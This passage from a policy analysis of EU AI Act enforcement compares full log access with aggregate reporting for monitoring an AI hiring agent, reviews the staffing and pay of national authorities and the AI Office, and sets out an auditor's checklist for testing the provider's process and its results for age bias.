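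Gardhouse and colleagues do not specify what form continuing visibility should take. In its fullest form, the authority would receive a live copy of every log. The hiring agent produces about 240,000 log entries a week, so an authority with 200 such products would receive 48 million a week. It would need automatic monitors to read them, and would have to deal with their false alarms. It would also hold detailed records about job applicants and recruiters from many companies, which thieves would want to steal and other parts of the government might want to use. Model suppliers would object that the logs reveal how their products work. A provider accused of missing a fault could reply that the authority had seen the same data and missed it too.

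A narrower version, like the register of totals suggested earlier for recruitment, would avoid most of these problems. Every four weeks, the provider could send the authority the number of applicants and shortlist places by age group, the dates of changes to the model and the agent, and the number of alarms with the time taken to resolve them. The plan already produces these figures, which would fit on a page. The authority could also use a test account to submit invented applications. The authority would learn nothing about individual applicants and little about trade secrets.

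Providers might define the figures in ways that flatter them, for instance by leaving out applications the agent dropped before ranking. The authority would therefore have to define each figure itself and occasionally check it against employers' records. Still, reporting regular totals would be a small burden compared with the harm an unnoticed bias could cause, and legislators should require it for hiring and credit systems, where it is clear what to count.

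### How ready the authorities are

An authority needs staff to review even a single page of figures. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities, and many missed the deadline, though some had acted by that autumn. Italy gave the work to its existing digital and cybersecurity agencies, while Ireland divided it among 15 public bodies. Member states were still settling the structure and staffing of their authorities when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026. A provider with customers in five countries may therefore deal with five different kinds of organisation.

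A German draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 full-time posts for the national body. The staff would also run a help desk for companies and a regulatory sandbox where they can test systems under supervision. If 30 of the staff examined products, and each thorough examination took one person two months, they could complete at most 180 examinations a year. That might be enough to investigate complaints, but it would leave most high-risk systems unexamined.

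The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, slightly below its target of 140, but they were spread across six units and many did not work on enforcement. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 working on the Act as a whole. METR, by comparison, employs 30 people, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, and works almost entirely on the risks of agents built on frontier models.

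Lower pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit technical staff. Gardhouse and colleagues put the basic salary for its senior technical posts at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical posts at METR. They also found no clear plan for how the AI Office would get the computing power it needs to test large models, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

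Member states must report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the rules for hiring systems start to apply, which leaves too little time to train many inspectors. In the first years, authorities will probably act mainly on complaints, incident reports and information from whistleblowers, and the quality of a provider's monitoring will depend a good deal on its customers and any auditors it hires.

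### An auditor's checklist for the hiring agent

An auditor needs to know whether the provider followed its plan and whether applicants were treated fairly as a result, and the checklist separates these questions. The auditor should choose the samples and the planted faults, because a provider that chooses them can avoid testing its weak points.

| Subject | Proof of process | Proof of result |
|---|---|---|
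| Log | Its hashes match those held by the time-stamping service | Its totals match the employers' applications and the email server's messages |
| Age groups | The provider calculated the gap every four weeks, with data from all 40 employers | The gap stays within the limit when the auditor recalculates it from employers' records |
| Thresholds | Each has a dated reason, and the provider kept the old versions | A planted two-point gap triggers the alarm |
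| Memory | Staff read 200 notes every month | The auditor's own sample contains no reference to age or a substitute for it |
| Human review | Recruiters received instructions and can overrule rankings | Recruiters reject planted filters that exclude people unfairly |
| Alarms | Each has an owner, a date and a decision | Planted faults lead to the right action within the planned time |
| Model changes | Test results are older than each release | Matched applications that differ only in age receive similar rankings from the version now in use |
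| Complaints | The provider answered each one on time | A repeat of the disputed cases supports the answers |
| Corrections | The file records the cause, the repair and the notices to employers | The same harm does not reappear in later records, whatever its cause |
| Incidents | Reports reached the authorities within the time limits | A search of older logs finds no serious incident that the provider failed to report |

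The auditor should start with the log, because several of the other tests rely on it. If the process is in order but the results are bad, the provider followed a plan that measured the wrong things or set the wrong limits, and must change it. If the results are good but the records are missing, the auditor can confirm only that the agent passed on the days of the audit, and the provider would have little to show an authority that asked about the previous year.
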